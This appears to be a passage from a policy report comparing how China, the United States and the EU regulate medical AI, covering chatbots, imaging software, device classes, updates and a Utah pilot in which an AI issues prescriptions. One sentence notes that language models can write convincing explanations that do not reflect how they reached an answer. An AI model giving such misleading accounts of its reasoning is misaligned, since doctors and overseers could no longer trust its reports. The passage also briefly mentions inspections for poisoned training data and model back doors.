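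The 2025 Opinions mention filing medical large models but don't say who would run the filing. Medical models could go through the CAC's existing procedure, perhaps with health officials advising on the medical questions. That would be easy to arrange, but it would miss the models inside hospitals, which would still be exempt. Health authorities could instead run a separate register, where they could include internal models and ask about clinical accuracy, but the developer of a public chatbot would then have to file twice.

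The Administrative Licensing Law also limits this choice, because ministries cannot create a new licence by notice. To bar unfiled models from hospitals altogether, the NHC would probably need support from a law or a State Council regulation. It could more easily tell public hospitals to report the models they use, and judge the hospitals on whether they had tested those models.

### Four products under the Chinese rules

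*Artificial intelligence-enabled healthcare access and user experience* makes the useful point that device rules, health-information rules and online-care rules govern different products, organisations and users. In China the differences look like this:

| Product | CAC | NHC | NMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health chatbot | Filing or registration, content duties and labels | Online care rules if it connects patients to doctors; without a licensed institution it may not diagnose or treat | Possible device registration if it claims to diagnose |
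| Record-drafting model used only inside a hospital | Interim measures probably do not apply | Rules on medical records and hospital management | Usually none, unless it also analyses the patient's condition |
| Lung-scan software sold to hospitals | Usually none | Rules on how hospitals and doctors use it | Device registration before sale |
| Online hospital whose AI proposes prescriptions | Rules for the patient-facing service; a tool that only doctors see may be exempt | Online care rules, including the ban on automatic prescriptions | Possible device registration for the decision-support software |

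Chatbots are subject to the most overlapping rules. Ant Group's health companion AQ, for example, offers health education, remote consultations and analysis of diagnostic reports, according to *Current application and future pathways of smart older adult care services*. Its operator may have to satisfy all three regulators, yet an answer that counts only as health information can reach millions of people without thorough testing by any of the three. The same paper reports more than 140 million AI-assisted medical interactions on iFlytek's Xiaoyi app, so even a small error rate could affect many users.

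The record-drafting model has the opposite problem, because no outside regulator has to examine it before the hospital switches it on. A drafted note can omit an allergy or invent a symptom, and the next doctor may rely on it. Professional guidance, which hospitals can ignore, partly fills the gap. In *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew on experts from nearly 30 institutions to advise hospitals that install DeepSeek, a Chinese language model that organisations can run on their own computers. They cover checks before installation, such as whether the model meets a clinical need and what legal and ethical risks it poses, as well as staff training, performance monitoring and emergency plans.

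The CAC's filing system largely does not apply to lung-scan software, because its maker sells a device to hospitals and does not offer information to the public online. Adding a language model that writes the radiologist's report would not change this as long as only the hospital used it. If the maker also let patients upload their own scans to an app for an AI-written explanation, the app would be a public generative service and would need a filing or registration alongside any device registration.

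An online hospital that files its AI model with the CAC must still follow the NHC's medical rules. Its app may use a recommendation algorithm to match patients with doctors and a language model to collect symptoms before the visit, and the CAC's rules apply to both. The prescribing tool may be open only to doctors, in which case the hospital can argue that those rules don't cover it because the public never uses it. But the NHC bans AI from writing prescriptions by itself, whether or not the model is filed, and the CAC's review of the model's political answers does not test whether a dose is safe.

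### Medical norms from outside the health ministry

Other bodies have also begun to write norms for medical AI. In June 2026 TC260, the committee behind the security assessment document, released a draft guide on the security of AI applications in health care. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports that under the draft, doctors remain the decision-makers and must review and confirm the diagnoses and treatment plans that AI proposes, taking account of the patient's history and lifestyle. Comments closed on 24 June. TC260's practical guides are technical advice, so even a final version would not bind hospitals by itself.

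Most of this repeats the NHC's position, but under the draft, hospitals should also tell patients how far AI is involved in their care, and patients may refuse it. The NHC's 2022 online care rules give patients no such choice. A refusal would be easy to honour when AI transcribes a doctor's dictated notes, but much harder when software sorts every scan before a radiologist opens it, because the hospital would need a separate process and enough staff to run it.

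In August 2026 the medical ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee released guidelines on AI medical imaging research. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that they cover algorithm development, trials and clinical use. Researchers must obtain participants' informed consent, which participants may withdraw at any time. Withdrawal is hard to carry out fully once developers have trained a model on someone's scans, because deleting the scans does not remove their influence on the model.

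The guidelines also bar using AI output as a final diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. For the maker of lung-scan software, the ban on exaggerating a model's performance and the call to reduce bias from unbalanced training samples may be more demanding. A developer that trained mostly on scans from large city hospitals would have reason to check its software on patients from rural clinics before advertising a single accuracy figure for everyone.

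## How does China's approach compare with those of the FDA and the European Union?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products and does not license doctors or supervise hospitals, so its Chinese counterpart is the NMPA rather than the NHC. In the United States, the NHC's work falls mostly to the states, which license doctors and define the practice of medicine. Federal law bars the FDA from interfering with a doctor's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient. Some state rules on AI resemble the NHC's. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, though therapists may still use it for paperwork. California requires clinics to add a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

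The European Union sets product law, but its treaties leave the organisation and delivery of medical care to the member states. A French hospital therefore follows EU rules on the software it buys and mainly French rules on what its doctors may do.

### How China classifies AI software

The NMPA issued guidance on classifying AI software in July 2021. According to the summary in *Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence Medical Software Products* (Mok, 2021), it covers stand-alone software that uses AI on "medical device data" for a medical purpose. These data are the images and measurements that devices produce, such as CT scans or heart traces. A patient's description of a cough is not device data, so a chatbot that works only from typed symptoms probably falls outside the guidance, even if it names a likely disease. The case for registration is much stronger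 if the chatbot interprets an uploaded scan.

China has three device classes, with the strictest control in Class III. An AI product's class depends on its intended use and the maturity of its algorithm. According to *AI Medical Devices and SaMDs* (Xu and Li, 2021), an algorithm has low maturity if no such product is on the market yet or if its safety and effectiveness are still unproven. Low-maturity software belongs in Class III if it helps with decisions, for instance by identifying a lesion, judging its nature or suggesting a drug. It belongs in Class II if it only processes or measures data for a doctor's reference.

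Mature algorithms can also be Class II or III, depending on the ordinary device catalogue, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose China chapter comes from the law firm Fangda Partners. The catalogue puts software in Class III if it finds lesions by itself and gives a clear diagnostic prompt, so a program that does this for lung nodules is in Class III whether or not its algorithm is mature.

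Wang (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare*, wrongly states that the NMPA classifies all AI medical software as Class III under this scheme. Other writers make the same mistake, perhaps because the best-known products are diagnostic aids. A draft inspection guide from Beijing's drug regulator expressly includes both Class II and Class III software among AI devices. APACMed, a device industry association, and Tsinghua University (2026) report in *人工智能医疗器械应用及发展研究报告* that about 142 AI devices had been approved by September 2025. Just over 86% were Class III, which leaves nearly 20 in a lower class. The real number of Class II products may be higher, because provincial regulators register those made in China.

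### What registration involves

The NMPA's review guidance of March 2022 sets out what makers must submit. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) condenses the guidance into a checklist with seven headings. A maker of lung-scan software, for example, would describe the algorithm, rate its risk as minor, moderate or major, and set requirements for data and performance. It would document where the scans came from, how it removed patients' identities and how specialists marked the nodules. It would also plot performance against the amount of training data to show that it had used enough data. Tests must cover missed nodules, false alarms and whether the software gives the same result twice. The maker would also supply a traceability table linking each requirement to the design, the source code, the tests and the risks.

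For "black box" algorithms, whose reasoning people cannot follow, makers must also analyse how results vary with factors such as the scanner, the mix of diseases and the type of lesion. A program that finds 95% of nodules overall might find a much smaller share in images from an old scanner in a county hospital. The maker can then restrict the program's use or add a warning to the instructions.

*A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists clinical trials as a requirement for Class II and III devices in China. More precisely, according to Chambers, makers must carry out a clinical evaluation unless they are exempt, and some can base it on published literature instead of a trial. Innovative products can also get a faster review through a special channel. Zhang and colleagues report that 47 AI products had entered this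 channel since 2018 and that it shortened the average review by 83 days.

Outsiders can seldom check how well a product met these requirements, because the NMPA publishes review summaries for only a few products. Liu and Yu, whose affiliations include a research institute of the device maker United Imaging, applied their checklist to the summary for a breast ultrasound program. They found information under six of the seven headings and nothing on traceability.

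In late 2026 the regulator gave more attention to how manufacturers operate. New inspection principles for stand-alone software took effect on 1 November. They contain 203 items, 41 of them critical, according to China News Service's *国家药监局印发《医疗器械生产质量管理规范独立软件检查指导原则》* (2026). Inspectors use them for production licences and for checks on products already on sale.

The NMPA's inspection centre released a draft set of AI-specific inspection points for comment on 8 October, as Sina's *核查中心公开征求《人工智能医疗器械检查要点（征求意见稿）》意见* (2026) reported, and published the final version on 10 November. The points direct inspectors to risks such as poisoned training data, hidden back doors in a model, model theft and data leaks, according to Sina's *《人工智能医疗器械检查要点》发布* (2026). They also cover work the maker contracts out. Beijing's draft guide is more concrete about data labelling, barring people who label data from also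 reviewing the labels or settling disagreements about them.

China also issued its first national quality standard for AI devices, GB/T 47941.1-2026, as CFi.CN's *AI医疗迈入合规量产时代* (2026) reported in October. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory.

### Approval counts

China continued to approve medical AI products in 2026. Economic Information Daily's *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* (2026) lists new Class III products for cervical cell slides, stomach lesions and chromosome analysis, as well as an orthopaedic surgical robot. United Imaging's AI company held 20 Class III certificates by July. According to Yicai's *上半年我国批准上市创新医疗器械42个* (2026), the NMPA approved 1,595 Class III devices in the first half of the year, but that figure includes devices without AI.

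| Place and date | Approvals | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 | 59 | Class III AI devices | Wang |
| China, December 2024 | 126 | Class III AI devices | Zhang and colleagues |
| China, September 2025 | About 142 | AI devices, over 86% of them Class III | APACMed and Tsinghua |
| China, October 2025 | Over 110 | Class III stand-alone software based on deep learning | Economic Information Daily |
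| United States, October 2024 | 1,016 | AI device authorisations | Zhang and colleagues |
| Europe, 2020 | Over 240 | AI devices, estimated from published studies | Liu and Yu |

The Chinese counts for 2023 and 2024 cover Class III AI devices, but the two for 2025 use other definitions, so the four figures do not form a single series. The American total is much larger partly because the FDA's list includes scanners and other hardware that contain AI, most of it in Class II. Dividing 1,016 by 126 therefore does not show how much stricter the NMPA is. Europe has no central public register of AI devices, so any total for it is an estimate.

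### The American route

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. A new type of product with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo procedure and then serve as the comparison for later products. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness directly.

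According to Wang, 96% of the FDA's AI devices are in Class II, the middle risk class. Lung-scan software counts as a device in both China and the United States because it analyses medical images, but a product that needs Class III registration in China can usually obtain Class II clearance in the United States. In 2020 the FDA moved software that detects lung nodules on X-rays from Class III down to Class II.

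Clearance saves makers from proving the same things repeatedly, but it can also let a new product rely on weak evidence from an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that about 43% of FDA-authorized AI devices lacked clinical validation data and only 28% had been tested prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrived. Tests on stored scans can show whether software finds nodules, but not whether radiologists who use it treat patients any better.

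Some software that advises doctors is not a device at all. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, it must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
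4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, without relying mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this test. It now generally does not enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The 2022 version had treated a single specific recommendation as grounds for regulation. The fourth condition remains, and APACMed and Tsinghua interpret the revision as keeping "black box" advice under strict control. Language models make this condition hard to apply, because they can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how they reached an answer. A doctor can check such an explanation against a guideline, but may not have time in an emergency.

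The exemption does not cover advice to patients. A public chatbot that explains what asthma is can stay outside device law as general information, but one intended to diagnose asthma may be a device even if it analyzes no scans. American law can therefore reach further than China's 2021 guidance, whose scope depends on whether software uses data from medical devices. However, a chatbot's status under American law depends largely on what its maker claims, and a disclaimer may not change how patients use it.

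The FDA has relied largely on its existing regulatory routes for generative AI devices. Its digital health advisory committee took up the subject in November 2024, and in January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on AI devices throughout their life cycle. CFi.CN reports that the FDA has since issued a framework with risk tiers for generative AI devices, but it gives neither the framework's title nor its date, so the report is not enough to establish that makers have new duties.

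### How each system handles updates

Since 2022, US law has allowed device makers to agree changes with the FDA in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes, how it will test them and what risks they bring. The maker of lung-scan software could propose to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each version only if it still found a set share of nodules in a fixed test. If the FDA accepts the plan, the updates it covers need no new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and, as Zhang and colleagues note, extended it from machine learning to all AI-enabled devices.

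The NMPA usually reviews a change after the maker has developed it. If retraining on more data significantly alters performance on the same test, the maker must apply for a change registration, apparently even if the software has improved. The maker can handle smaller changes through its own quality system. According to Chambers, software that keeps learning from patients must have that function switched off, or used only for research, until the NMPA approves the result. These rules protect hospitals from software that changes without warning, but they can leave hospitals using software with a known weakness while the maker waits for approval.

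### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software more strictly than American law does. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software in any of these classes needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that member states authorise to assess products. Lung-scan software clearly needs one, although the maker and the notified body may disagree about how much harm a missed cancer could cause, and therefore which class applies.

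The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if its AI needs this outside assessment. Makers must manage risks, use relevant and representative data, keep technical documentation, and design the software so that people can oversee it. Most of these requirements overlap with device law and the NMPA's checklist. The notified body can assess compliance with the Act and device law together. Changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications under the Act.

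Hospitals also have duties under the AI Act, as "deployers" of high-risk AI. They must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the software, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. They must also tell their workers before introducing the software. These duties are the closest EU counterpart to the NHC's work because they concern how AI is used, although the Act does not regulate who may diagnose or prescribe.

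Neither makers nor hospitals have to meet these duties yet. The Act originally applied them to medical devices from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The date is now 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage. APACMed and Tsinghua's account of a double burden from August 2026 is therefore out of date.

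In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into another part of the AI Act, where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly. The Commission could instead apply those requirements through device law. Makers would have fewer overlapping rules, but hospitals' duties could disappear unless lawmakers put them elsewhere. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change, and they have until August 2028, when the current duties begin.

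A public chatbot that offers only general health information is not a medical device in the EU, and the Act mainly requires its provider to make clear that people are talking to a machine. If the provider intends it to diagnose individual patients, Rule 11 applies and the chatbot will probably count as high-risk AI. In China, the CAC's filing review concentrates on content, while no EU body has to approve a chatbot's political answers before launch.

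| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates the product? | NMPA; provincial regulators for Chinese-made Class II devices | FDA | Notified bodies assess it; national authorities supervise the market |
| Who regulates its use? | NHC and local health authorities | Mainly the states | Member states, plus the AI Act's duties on hospitals from August 2028 |
| What do they check before launch? | Data, algorithm, performance and clinical evidence; CAC review for public generative AI | Usually equivalence to an existing device | Safety, performance and clinical evidence; AI Act requirements from August 2028 |
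| How do they handle updates? | New approval for significant changes | Pre-agreed plans, or a new submission for significant changes | New assessment for significant changes; the AI Act accepts changes specified in advance |
| Do they control content? | Yes, through CAC rules and review before public launch | No general review before launch | No political review; disclosure and labelling duties |

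### Prescriptions in China and Utah

The approaches differ most sharply on prescribing, which is more a matter of medical practice than of products. The NHC bans AI from writing online prescriptions by itself, but Utah allowed a pilot to begin on 5 October 2026 in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

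The first stage resembles the difficult case under the NHC's rules, in which software drafts a prescription and a doctor approves it. From the 101st patient, the AI prescribes before any doctor reviews its decision, which the NHC clearly bans. China would not allow the service for new patients even if a human doctor provided it, because its online care rules require first consultations to be in person.

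Utah chose a fairly safe place to start, since a poor choice of acne cream rarely does lasting harm, though some of these drugs are unsuitable in pregnancy. Even so, 500 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If one patient in 1,000 suffered serious harm, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the first 500. Physicians will have to find any mistakes missed in the first two stages by reviewing the weekly samples, which could take years if they read only a few cases a week.
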